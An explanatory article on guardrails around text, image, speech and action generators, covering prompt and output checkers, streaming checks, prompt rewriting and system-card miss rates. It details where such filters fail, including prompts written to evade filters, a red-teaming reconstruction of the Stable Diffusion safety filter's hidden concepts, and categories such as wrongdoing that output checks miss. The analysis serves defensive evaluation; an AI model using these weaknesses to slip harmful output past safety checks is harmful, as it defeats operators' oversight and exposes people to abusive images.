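# External controls on image, audio and structured-output generators: what carries over from text and what does not

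## What is a control wrapper, and what does it need from the output it controls?

A generative model is a program that has learned from examples to produce new material, such as text, images, speech, video, molecular designs or commands for other machines. A control wrapper is software outside the model that checks, blocks, edits or constrains its inputs and outputs without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers mostly call it a guardrail. *Foundation Models as Guardrails*, a 2025 survey by Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, describes an external layer that blocks, modifies or flags content and that an operator can replace without retraining the model. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) uses the term "wrapper-level filters". The other approach, alignment training, adjusts the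 weights so that the model tends to produce acceptable output. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using both, because training improves average behaviour but still leaves failures under unusual or hostile prompts.

Control wrappers developed around text. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners, found that existing content filters mainly handle the English text going into and out of chatbots. How much of a wrapper carries over to a picture or a robot movement depends on which properties of text it relies on.

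### One request, from prompt to release

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which household cleaners one must never mix. The wrapper first runs a prompt check, which assesses the request before the model generates anything. The crudest check is a list of forbidden words. More often now, the check is a second language model, usually a smaller one, which receives the request with a written policy and returns a label. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, describes a family of such checkers. They label content as safe, unsafe or controversial, which means that its harmfulness depends on the application. The question about cleaners could plausibly be labeled controversial, since nearly everyone who asks it wants to avoid an accident, but the answer would also inform the rare person who wants to cause harm.

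The operator can stop a borderline request or let it through and rely on the next check. The Qwen Team found that public test sets are less consistent with each other on prompts than on answers, and suspects this is because their makers differ on this choice, with some rejecting any risky prompt and others accepting a borderline one if the reply is harmless.

If the request passes, the model generates its output. A language model is autoregressive, meaning it produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, each conditioned on those before it. At every step it computes a probability for each entry in a fixed vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats.

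Next, the output check judges the finished output before the user receives it. The checker sees the question with the answer, because a sentence that is harmless after one question may be a dangerous instruction after another. If the answer passes, the wrapper releases it. If not, the wrapper can send a standard refusal, remove the offending part or ask the model to try again. The check can produce a miss, which is an output that breaks the policy but passes, or a false block, which is an acceptable request or output that the check stops. The operator sets a threshold on the checker's score, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

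### When to call the checker

Chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a wrapper has to decide when to check the output. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents this choice as a schedule Γ, which lists the token positions at which the wrapper calls the checker. For an answer of T tokens, checking only the complete answer is Γ = (T), and checking after every token is Γ = (1, 2, ..., T). The SentGuard system calls the checker at the end of each sentence, Γ = (τ₁, τ₂, ..., T). At each scheduled position, the checker estimates the probability that the text so far is unsafe, given the question, and the wrapper intervenes when that probability reaches a threshold η.

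Yu and colleagues timed these options by replaying test answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with a checker that took 36 milliseconds per call. A single check at the end adds only 36 milliseconds, but at 40 tokens a second the answer takes four seconds to write, and the operator must either keep the user waiting until then or show unchecked text. Pausing the model for a check after every chunk adds 576 milliseconds. SentGuard avoids most of this delay by having the model write the next chunk into a hidden buffer while the checker examines the current one. Even at 160 tokens a second, ten tokens take 62.5 milliseconds to write, which is longer than a check, so only the last call adds time and the total delay is 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the checker falls slightly behind on each chunk and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. These figures measure the delay at the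 end of the answer. The first words still reach the reader one chunk late, or about half a second at 20 tokens a second.

Checking after every token requires a faster checker. Resubmitting the whole text to an ordinary checker every 32 tokens takes more computation each time as the answer grows. Qwen3Guard-Stream never rereads the answer, because it adds a small classification layer to a language model that keeps its computations on earlier tokens. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka et al., 2026) reports between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision for several streaming checkers. An eight-billion-parameter language model needs about 9.8 milliseconds to write one token, so even the slowest of these checkers finishes just before the next token arrives.

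Judging an output early means judging it with less context, which the Qwen Team reports lowers F1 by about two points. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of harmful items found. To avoid alarms over a single odd token, Qwen3Guard-Stream reports a problem only after two flagged tokens in a row. In one test, annotators marked the sentence where each of 813 answers turned harmful, and the first alarm fell inside that sentence about 86% of the time. On answers that included the model's rambling reasoning, it raised the alarm within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases.

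Sentence-level checking gives the checker more text to judge. Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. The false-alarm rate reached 15.2% on one of the sets, and another of the five is the team's own. A checker that judges finished text well may not judge unfinished text as well. When Yu and colleagues trained the same checker only on complete answers, it caught 61.3% of unsafe answers within two sentences on WildGuardTest, a public test set, compared with 88.7% when the training data also included partial answers.

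Qwen3Guard-Stream tries to detect the point at which an answer becomes unsafe, whereas StreamGuard, a system by Kavumba and colleagues, predicts how harmful the completed answer is likely to be. To train it, they had four language models each write four continuations of every partial answer in the training data, scored each completed version for harm, and used the average score as the value to predict. An answer that has announced bomb-making instructions but not yet given the first step should therefore score high. On the same 813 answers, StreamGuard missed 4.9% and the Qwen checker of equal size missed 7.9%. Their false-alarm rates on a separate set of harmless answers were almost the same (4.5% and 4.6%). However, in 91% of the 813 answers the marked sentence is the first one, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well the checkers detect harm that emerges late in a long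 answer.

### Five properties of text

All these schemes rely on five properties of text. Text has none of them completely.

When the output is text, a checker can compare it directly with a written policy. The Qwen policy is a set of definitions; its entry on personal information, for instance, covers the unauthorised sharing of names, addresses and medical records. The checker receives the definitions and the answer in a single prompt, and anyone who disputes the verdict can compare the two. The wording still leaves room for disagreement. The largest Qwen checker scores 91.4 on the Aegis test set when its "controversial" labels count as unsafe and 76.0 when they count as safe. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the same model with the same labels scores 68.8 and 81.3 respectively, because the two test sets draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. Checkers also perform far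 better in some languages than in others. WildGuard, an earlier checker, scores 93.9 on the English prompts in one multilingual test and 17.3 on the Arabic ones. The largest Qwen3Guard-Stream model has a smaller gap, with scores of 92.6 and 81.2.

An autoregressive model does not revise earlier text, so the first three sentences on the screen are the first three sentences of the finished answer, and a reader can already make sense of them. Later text can still change their meaning. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, gives the minimal example of a rule that looks for the whole word "cat", which matches a text that breaks off at "cat" but stops matching when the next chunk begins with "s". Frost proves that, for a narrow class of rules in which two word patterns must both occur, a monitor can track such changes exactly and stop the same chunk as a full rescan would. The monitor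 made no errors in 101,653 test cases. Frost states that this is not evidence of semantic safety. A later sentence can turn an earlier one into a quotation or a warning, and no comparable proof covers such changes.

At each step of generation, the model chooses from a finite vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, after assigning a probability to every one. A wrapper with access to those probabilities can set some to zero. Constrained decoding does this at each step to every token that would break a given grammar or schema, which guarantees the form of the output. Ramnauth and colleagues note that such methods act on surface properties like syntax and don't ensure that the content is correct. A date field, for example, will hold a date, but it may be the wrong one.

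A wrapper can also hold back text one sentence at a time with little inconvenience to the reader, because adults read roughly four English words a second and current models write several times faster. Nobody can recall a chunk once it has left the system, so Frost's monitor decides on each chunk before releasing it. Deciding early can block acceptable text. In one of Frost's worked examples, a rule blocks text that contains both "color" and "shape" as whole words. The monitor blocks as soon as "shape" arrives, although an "s" at the start of the next chunk would have made the text acceptable. To wait for that letter, the monitor would have to hold back every chunk that ends in a complete word.

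Finally, much of the harm in text lies in the words themselves, so a checker can recognise an insult, a published home address or a working recipe for a weapon from the conversation alone. Other categories in the same policies depend on facts outside the text. The Qwen policy forbids demonstrably false claims about public figures, which a checker can identify only by comparing them with the facts, and the unauthorised reproduction of protected works, which requires knowledge of the originals and their licences. Harm can also build up over time. Ramnauth and colleagues, who have deployed conversational systems in autism therapy and in schools, describe assistants that drift into giving unsuitable advice although each reply is acceptable on its own. François and colleagues imagine a banking assistant that may view balances, save payment templates and schedule transfers. Each permission is ordinary,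 but together they allow a series of small payments that never triggers a limit.

### How the other generators work

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over several steps. They typically have three main components: a text encoder, an autoencoder and a denoising network. The text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors. The autoencoder, which the developers train beforehand, converts images to and from a compressed numerical form called the latent. In the first Stable Diffusion models, open-weight (downloadable) models from 2022, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels (786,432 numbers) becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each (16,384). The denoising network works on this grid, and the decoder, the second half of the autoencoder, then turns the result into pixels.

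The network learns by repairing damage. During training the developers take the latent x₀ of a real image and mix it with random noise ε:

xₜ = aₜ · x₀ + bₜ · ε

The weight aₜ falls from one towards zero as the noise level t rises, while bₜ grows. The network receives xₜ, the noise level and the vectors from the text encoder, and learns to estimate the noise. To generate, the system starts from a grid of pure noise, lets the network estimate the noise in it, removes part of that estimate and repeats. Twenty to fifty steps are common, and models built for speed need only a few. Each noise estimate ε̂ also implies a guess at the finished latent:

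x̂₀ = (xₜ − bₜ · ε̂) / aₜ

Early guesses are blurred because many pictures could fit the same noisy grid. The broad layout settles first and fine detail last. Every cell of the grid changes at every step, so no part of the picture is final before the end. Flow-matching models learn a direction of travel between noise and image, but otherwise run the same way.

A wrapper can therefore act on the prompt (which is ordinary text), the intermediate grids, or the decoded picture. An in-generation check is a decision based on the model's intermediate states, made while the model is still producing the output. The checker for the finished picture is often a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text.

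Other image generators are autoregressive. A tokeniser divides the picture into patches and replaces each with the closest entry in a learned codebook, so that the image becomes a sequence of numbered tokens. OpenAI's first DALL-E, from 2021, used 1,024 tokens per image, in a 32 by 32 grid, drawn from a codebook of 8,192. The model predicts the tokens one after another, as a language model predicts words, and a decoder converts the completed grid into pixels. In the simplest ordering, the model works row by row, so halfway through it has generated the tokens for the upper half of the picture. Some newer designs predict a coarse version of the whole image first and then finer ones. An image token has no fixed meaning. The same codebook entry can be used in a patch of sky and in a patch of fabric, and how it looks after decoding depends on its neighbours.

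Spoken dialogue systems come in two designs. In the older one, a recogniser transcribes the user's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a synthesiser reads it aloud, so the complete reply exists as text before anyone hears it. In the newer one, a speech-to-speech model takes in sound and produces sound directly. It relies on an audio codec, which turns a waveform into tokens as the tokeniser does for a picture. In Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, the codec represents one second of sound as 12.5 frames of eight tokens each. Those tokens carry the voice, pace and intonation along with the words. Moshi also predicts a running text of its own speech, but other speech-to-speech models need not produce any text. Yu and colleagues limit SentGuard to text partly because unsafe content in audio may unfold continuously, with no explicit sentence boundaries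 at which to call a checker. They expect that speech will need other ways of dividing the signal.

Music generators use codec tokens or diffusion. Video generators mostly use diffusion on a latent with time, height and width axes. Many denoise all the frames of a clip together, so the frames are all finished at the same time. Others produce a video in successive segments, each conditioned on those before it.

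The remaining generators produce output for a machine or a laboratory. When a language model fills in a database record or the arguments of a function call, it produces tokens as it does for any other text, but the program that receives them requires a fixed schema and may reject or misinterpret anything else. Molecular generators can also work with strings. Ethanol is "CCO" in the common SMILES notation, and a protein can be written as a sequence over an alphabet of twenty amino acids. Other molecular generators use diffusion to place atoms in three-dimensional space.

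When a model chooses actions, its output changes the state of its environment. Ramnauth and colleagues treat such a model as a policy in the robotics sense, meaning a rule that selects the next tool call, database entry or robot command. A vision-language-action model controls a robot using a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf". Some versions divide the range of each joint or gripper movement into numbered steps, often 256, and predict the numbers as tokens. Others use diffusion or flow matching to produce a short burst of continuous motion, which the robot carries out before the model receives the next image.

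## Can checking the prompt stand in for checking the image?

An image generator takes its prompt as ordinary text, so the easiest way to put an existing wrapper around it is to keep the prompt check and drop the output check, as some commercial products do. Cloudflare's gateway passes requests from a company's applications to AI models, and its guardrails check the text with Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained to classify harmful content. According to Cloudflare's *Supported model types*, the gateway checks only the prompt if it cannot identify the type of model. When it identifies an image generator, it also checks the response, but such responses often contain a link instead of the picture. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* explains that the guardrails treat the link as text and don't retrieve the image. Portkey, which runs a similar gateway, applies guardrails only where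 it can extract text from the request or the response.

Amazon and OpenAI do offer checks that look at pictures. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* describes the filter on Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running AI models, and OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a free model that developers can call from their own applications. They cover the following:

| Kind of content | Amazon Bedrock | OpenAI's moderation model |
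|---|---|---|
| Sexual | text and images | text and images |
| Sexual, involving minors | no separate category | text only |
| Violence | text and images | text and images |
| Self-harm | no separate category | text and images |
| Hate | text and images | text only |
| Insults or harassment | text and images | text only |
| Crime and other misconduct | text; images in four regions | text only |
| Attempts to bypass safeguards | text; images in four regions | no category |
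| Any of these in audio | none listed | not supported |

The four regions are Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Tokyo. In eight others, AWS offers the image filter as a preview without the misconduct and bypass categories. Developers have to switch on the image filter themselves, because only the text filter runs by default. Bedrock also has filters for banned topics, specific words and personal information, but AWS's *Create your guardrail* says only that the content filters cover images.

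OpenAI's model gives an image sent without text a score of 0 in every text-only category. A photograph of a hate symbol would therefore score 0 for hate. An application could treat that score as a clean result unless it also checks the field that lists the input types behind each score. OpenAI has a separate classifier for suspected images of child sexual abuse, open to approved organisations.

### Why the prompt does not settle the picture

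AWS notes in its sample code for image generators that the prompt "A gun" should trigger the violence filter. A model given that prompt could generate a pistol aimed at somebody's head or a flintlock in a museum case. The filter's violence category covers weapon imagery "with the intent to harm", but the prompt contains no indication of intent.

A diffusion model's output depends partly on chance. The software computes the model's starting noise from a number called the seed, so the same prompt gives a different picture with each seed. Six-CD, a set of test prompts, includes a risky prompt only if it produced an unsafe picture in at least four of five attempts, according to *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

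The model also has to invent whatever the prompt doesn't specify. "A couple on a beach at sunset" leaves out what the couple is wearing, so the model fills that in from the pictures it learned from. Conversely, a prompt can contain a word that filters look for but ask for nothing objectionable. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caption about bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones".

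A separate filter may also interpret the prompt differently from the generator. The prompt influences the picture only through the generator's text encoder, and the filter usually has its own encoder, trained on other data. A slang term may therefore have a clear meaning in one encoder and almost none in the other.

With editing, the instruction is even less informative, because the result also depends on the picture the user supplies. "Change the clothes to a swimsuit" is a reasonable instruction for a photograph of a shop mannequin, and a colleague's staff portrait is harmless. Applying that instruction to the portrait produces a picture the colleague never agreed to, but a check that examines the instruction and the portrait separately would pass both.

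### The same prompts on five models

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba measured how loosely prompts and pictures correspond. To build the 10,000 prompts in their RevGen benchmark, they collected images from the internet and had a vision-language model describe each one, in English and Chinese, as a prompt that should reproduce it. A language model then added cartoon and film characters to some of the harmless prompts. Five characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob, count as forbidden. Other characters were included to provoke false alarms, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears", which resembles the forbidden robot cat Doraemon. The researchers then grouped similar prompts and capped the number from each group.

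They ran every prompt once on five open-weight image models and had another model, Qwen3.7-Plus, label the results. The 2,400 pornographic prompts produced pornographic images 30.5% of the time on Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2-klein-base-9B, 76.9% on Tencent's HunyuanImage-2.1, and 47.1%, 51.7% and 64.1% on the other three. Gory prompts were more predictable, producing gory images 72% to 91% of the time, while prompts for Elsa produced a recognisable Elsa 21.6% to 67.4% of the time. Prompts outside a risk group rarely produced images with that risk, and the rate was at most 3.2% for any such group on any model.

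Suppose a prompt check blocks 1,000 of these pornographic prompts. On FLUX.2, about 305 of them would have produced a pornographic picture, so the check stops about 695 harmless results. On HunyuanImage, it stops about 231 harmless results. Because the prompts are the same, the operator can't choose a sensible threshold without measuring how the particular generator behaves, and has to measure again after each update. The rate also depends on the source of the prompts. Pornographic prompts from T2ISafety, an older benchmark, produced pornographic pictures in only 3.0% of cases on FLUX.2 and 19.2% on HunyuanImage.

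Whether all 695 are false blocks depends on the operator's policy. RevGen grades prompts from 0 to 5 and counts them as pornographic from level 3 up, which includes lingerie and see-through fabric, but it counts a picture as pornographic only if it shows genitals, nipples or explicit sexual acts. A faithful picture of someone in lingerie therefore counts as harmless. An operator who forbids such pictures would count fewer of the 695 as false blocks.

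A prompt check also lets some harm through. On one model, 3.2% of the 7,896 prompts outside the gore group gave a gory picture. If the labels are right, even a perfect reading of the prompts would miss these pictures, about 250 in all. Wang and colleagues checked about 1,000 labelled pictures by hand and found the labelling model more than 98% accurate, but an error rate of even one or two per cent could account for many of those 250. They also used the same seed throughout, so the results don't show how often a prompt that gave a harmless picture once would do so again.

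Three kinds of prompt classifier that Wang and colleagues tested on RevGen show the same problem. At their working thresholds, the classifiers flagged 93% to 99% of the requests that had led to an unsafe picture, but also 35% to 49% of those that had led to a safe one. Roughly half of the benchmark's requests lead to unsafe pictures, and many of the rest are borderline. Most users of a public service would therefore get far fewer false alarms, though an art teacher preparing a lesson on the nude might get them constantly.

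### What a prompt check does well

An operator may still want a prompt check, because it is quick and runs before the picture is generated. Wang and colleagues needed between 5 and 28 seconds to generate one picture on an Nvidia H20 chip, while Llama Guard typically adds about half a second to a request on Cloudflare. If the check blocks a request, the operator spends no time generating the picture, and a picture that would have been illegal never exists on its servers.

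The prompt can also reveal a purpose that isn't visible in the picture. A request for a profile photo for a fake investment adviser might produce a smiling man in a suit, and a check on the finished picture would have no grounds to stop it. Operators will also refuse some requests, such as any for sexual images of children, even if the resulting images would be harmless.

### Sharing the generator's encoder

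A filter that uses the same encoder as the generator at least works from the same representation of the prompt. Qi and colleagues built SafeGuider on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which turns a prompt into 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. One vector belongs to a marker at the end of the prompt. They found that this vector works as a summary, because the marker draws on every word before it, and that the vectors for harmful and harmless prompts form separate clusters. A small three-layer network turns the vector into a safety score between 0 and 1, and SafeGuider treats a prompt as unsafe if it scores 0.5 or less. The team assembled 19,860 prompts to train and test the network, holding back about a fifth for testing.

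Qi and colleagues report that, in tests that included prompts people had written to get past filters, SafeGuider missed at most 5.48% of the harmful prompts in any set. It wrongly flagged 0.70% of captions in one harmless set and 0.15% in another. On the set where SafeGuider did worst, OpenAI's text filter, which OpenAI designed to judge text and not to predict pictures, missed 91%. Two open-source filters missed about 25% of the same set but refused 29% to 73% of the harmless captions.

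These tests are easier for a prompt check than RevGen is. Qi and colleagues count every prompt in a harmful set as harmful, whatever image it produces, so blocking one always counts as correct. Their harmless prompts are captions from large photograph collections (one describes a woman flying a kite in a park) and were not chosen to be borderline.

On RevGen, Wang and colleagues compared classifiers that use the generators' own encoders with two that use separate ones. The classifiers on the generators' encoders wrongly flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, and the other two flagged 8.0% and 13.1%. But most of the generators' encoders are language models with four to eight billion parameters, while the separate encoders have fewer than 300 million, so the advantage may come from size as much as from sharing the generator's encoder. The advantage also nearly disappears when the classifiers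 are judged by the picture, because a better reading of the prompt does not reveal what the generator will do with it. Among requests that had led to a safe picture, the classifiers on the generators' encoders flagged almost as many as the better of the two separate classifiers, differing by at most 1.7 percentage points on any model.

Using the generator's encoder also requires access to it, which customers of a closed image service don't have. A generator with a different encoder may need a new classifier, and Qi and colleagues had to retrain theirs for one of the two encoders in FLUX.1. They suggest that an operator can instead run a copy of CLIP, the encoder in Stable Diffusion, alongside any generator, but this brings back the mismatch when the generator uses a different encoder.

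### Changing the prompt instead of refusing it

A service can also respond to a risky prompt by altering it until the picture is likely to be acceptable. SafeGuider does this by deleting tokens. It first removes each token in turn and measures how much the safety score rises. Then it tries combinations of deletions, starting with the tokens that matter most, and keeps the six best candidates in every round for up to 25 rounds. It looks for a version with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose summary vector e′ still resembles the original vector e. The measure of resemblance is the cosine similarity:

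similarity(e′, e) = (e′ · e) / (‖e′‖ ‖e‖)

This is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, and SafeGuider requires at least 0.5.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the deletions removed 82% to 93% of the nudity a detector had found in the original pictures, depending on the test set. Some explicit pictures still came through, so rewriting does not replace an output check. Rewriting also raised the average time per picture from about 65 seconds to 77. When Qi and colleagues also rewrote harmless captions, the pictures matched their captions slightly less well (the CLIP score, which compares a picture with a text, fell from 28.41 to 28.29), so SafeGuider rewrites only the prompts it has flagged. They show examples in which the harmless part of a risky request survives, but report no score for how much of it survives.

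Other methods edit the vectors of the prompt's words instead of the words themselves, removing the part that points towards a forbidden concept. Wang and colleagues compared an existing method, SAFREE, with their own, SAGE, on prompts that their classifier had flagged. Depending on the generator, SAFREE turned 21% to 58% of the unsafe pictures into safe ones, and SAGE 30% to 68%. When a flagged prompt and its original picture were both harmless, SAFREE changed the meaning of the picture in 2.6% to 10.0% of cases and SAGE in 1.2% to 7.5%. Both methods removed the least harm on HunyuanImage-2.1, the model that most often produced pornography from the pornographic prompts. Unless the service tells users about a safety edit, they can't distinguish its effect from a generator's failure to follow the prompt.

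### Judging the instruction together with the uploaded picture

For image editing, the obvious remedy is to check the instruction and the picture together. OpenAI's moderation model and Bedrock's ApplyGuardrail function accept both in one request. *Add Image Moderation to OCI Generative AI Guardrails* describes the same option for Oracle's cloud.

A service that accepts both may still not detect what the instruction would do to the picture, and its categories may not fit. The swimsuit edit harms a real person, and the closest category in OpenAI's list is probably harassment, but the model checks for harassment in text alone, and the text here is harmless. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy by category for text only, from tests in September 2024, so a developer who relies on the model for edits would first have to test it on pairs of images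 and instructions like this one.

A vision-language model with a written policy would suit the task better. It could decide from the portrait and the instruction whether the result would show an identifiable person undressed or in a humiliating situation. It would still be predicting the picture, though, and the generator may add something that was in neither the portrait nor the instruction.

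## How well can a classifier judge a finished image?

An output check can examine the finished picture directly instead of predicting it from the prompt. The difficulty is turning hundreds of thousands of colour values into a verdict under a policy written in words.

### From similarity scores to written policies

The first Stable Diffusion models came with a check of this kind. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, from CompVis, the research group that released those models, describes the check as built on CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder as well as the text encoder that SafeGuider uses to judge prompts. CLIP's developers trained the two encoders together on captioned pictures, so that a picture and a text describing it get vectors that point in similar directions. The vector of a phrase can therefore be used to detect pictures of what the phrase names.

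The checker's developers encoded 17 phrases in advance and stored the vectors c₁ to c₁₇, each with its own threshold tᵢ. When a picture is ready, the image encoder turns it into a vector v, and the checker computes a score for each phrase:

sᵢ = similarity(v, cᵢ) − tᵢ + a

The similarity is the same cosine measure that SafeGuider uses. If any score is above zero, the software replaces the picture with a black one. The term a is normally zero, but it rises to 0.01 if the picture is close enough to one of three other vectors that represent young children. If a phrase has a threshold of 0.20 and a picture has a similarity of 0.195, the checker would pass the picture. It would block the same picture if it also seemed to show a child.

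This design detects only what is on the list. CompVis published the vectors without the phrases, but Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) that all 17 concern sexual content, so the checker has no vector for gore. A short phrase also can't specify exceptions, such as a medical diagram. The model card gives no test results, but it repeats a warning from CLIP's developers that performance can depend heavily on the choice of categories.

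A service can also check uploaded photographs against a database of known illegal images. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator built into GPT-4o, describes such matching for child sexual abuse material. Newly generated images are not in any database, so OpenAI runs a classifier on them.

Newer output checks use vision-language models. Such a model divides the picture into patches, converts each into a vector, and processes the vectors together with the text of a policy, which can include definitions and exceptions. The operator can change the policy by editing this text. ShieldGemma 2, which Google released in 2025, scores a picture by the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the picture breaks a given policy. LlavaGuard, a 2024 system by Helff and colleagues, returns a verdict, a category and a written reason.

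A classifier trained on photographs may work less well on generated pictures. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five conventional classifiers and three vision-language models on about 10,000 photographs and generated pictures, which annotators had labelled as safe or unsafe under 11 categories. The classifiers trained only on photographs tended to do worse on generated pictures, where a painterly style or a grid of several scenes could mislead them. Vision-language models have improved a lot since then. The one that labelled the RevGen pictures was reliable on generated images, but it only had to recognise pornography, gore and a few cartoon characters, which are all plainly visible.

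### The image check on its own

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) covers more kinds of harm and reports the image check separately from the prompt check. OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures and generated 3,112 pictures from them. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to determine whether the picture broke the policy. OpenAI then measured how many of the violating pictures each check would have stopped. It repeated the test in "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons and searches the web before it draws.

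| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, the image check missed 87 violating pictures, and the prompt check would have stopped 60 of those. Adding the prompt check helps because the two often fail on different pictures. The image check missed 12.7% of violating pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%, so if their failures were unrelated, about 2.9% would escape both. The actual figure is 3.9%, so a few pictures are hard for both.

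Thinking mode produces far fewer violating pictures, because OpenAI trained it to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture. Yet both checks catch a smaller share of those that remain. OpenAI does not explain the drop, but perhaps the remaining violations are closer to the policy's boundary or less related to the wording of the request. The two effects almost cancel out, so 0.87% of all pictures generated in standard mode break the policy and escape both checks, compared with 0.84% in thinking mode. The same classifier can therefore have a much lower catch rate when it is paired with a better generator.

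The grader is also a model, and if it misreads a picture in the same way as the image check, the picture counts as safe. The card also gives no false-block rate. The other 2,427 pictures in standard mode were acceptable, and all count as safe outcomes even if a check would have stopped them.

### Which harms the checks miss

OpenAI released Images 2.5 in September 2026, in two versions named Sunburst and Flare. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first compares the request with the policy. A second model, which OpenAI trained to reason about policies and the intent behind a prompt, then examines all text and pictures before they reach the generator. To detect harmful edits, OpenAI also analyses an uploaded picture together with the instruction. The second model then judges the finished picture before the user receives it.

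OpenAI again used prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures. Each attempt ended in a safe picture, a block, or a violating picture that the checks would have let through. Sunburst's overall miss rate was 1.09%, but this figure includes the many attempts that ended in a safe picture and gave the checks nothing to catch. A better measure of the checks divides the misses by the attempts that did not end in a safe picture:

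miss share = missed / (missed + blocked)

The last two columns of this table apply that formula to OpenAI's percentages.

| Category | Safe picture (Sunburst) | Blocked (Sunburst) | Missed (Sunburst) | Miss share (Sunburst) | Miss share (Flare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 3% | 3% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 4% | 14% |
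| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 5% | 5% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 4% | 8% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6% | 11% |
| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 22% | 26% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6% | 7% |

The checks miss about 0.6% of sexual content on Sunburst and 22% of wrongdoing. The card does not give the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages fit 193 sexual prompts and 245 about wrongdoing. If those counts are right, the checks missed one of 173 sexual attempts and seven of 32 involving wrongdoing. With so few wrongdoing cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 40%, but even 9% is well above the plausible maximum of about 3% for sexual content. The perfect score for extremism is much weaker evidence because it appears to rest on six blocked attempts.

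One likely reason for the gap is that nudity is visible in the image, while much wrongdoing depends on facts outside it. A picture of a bank statement is a forgery only if the account doesn't exist, and a diagram of a lock can come from a burglar's notes or a locksmith's course. This explanation doesn't fit every row. Gore is as visible as nudity, yet Flare's miss share for violence is 14%. The harm in a fake political photograph also depends on outside facts, yet Sunburst's miss share there is only 4%, although that figure seems to come from a single miss.

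Visibility probably accounts for part of the gap. The generator may also contribute by turning most requests about wrongdoing into harmless pictures, so that only the subtle cases reach the output check. But that can't be the whole explanation, because hateful and political prompts end in safe pictures just as often, and the checks miss far fewer of the unsafe ones.

False blocks also affect these figures. The "blocked" column includes requests that the system stopped before it drew anything. Some of those would have led to an acceptable picture, as many did in RevGen, and counting them as correct blocks makes the miss share look smaller. False blocks can't explain the gap, though, because the miss share for sexual content would reach 22% only if all but about four of the 172 blocks were false.

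OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that the results apply to one fixed set of prompts. Labeling errors probably matter most for wrongdoing. If the grader can't tell that a bank statement is forged, it labels the image safe, and the table doesn't count the miss. The results for the older Images 2.0 show how much miss rates depend on the test. Its miss rate in the September card is 1.64%, nearly twice the 0.87% that the April card's figures imply for standard mode. OpenAI doesn't say whether it changed the prompts, the policy or the grader.

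The September card also uses McNemar's test to check whether the new versions differ from Images 2.0. The test compares two systems on the same prompts and considers only those where the outcomes differ. Both new versions turned significantly more prompts into safe pictures, but neither had a significantly lower miss rate. The improvement therefore seems to come from what the generator draws, and the data don't show that the checks got better at catching unsafe pictures.

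OpenAI's Images 2.6, released in November 2026, can also make short animations. According to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), the system card reports miss rates of 1.72% for Sunburst and 2.14% for Flare on 3,077 prompts, with no statistically significant overall difference from version 2.5. OpenAI acknowledges that an animation's movement or frame order can break the policy even if every frame is acceptable, and that such violations remain hard to detect.

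### What the pixels do not show

A successful swimsuit edit of the colleague's portrait looks like millions of harmless photographs of people in swimsuits. The picture doesn't show whether the colleague agreed to it, so a classifier can't determine that from the image, however good image recognition becomes. The wrapper would need a record of consent, or a rule that makes one unnecessary, such as refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph.

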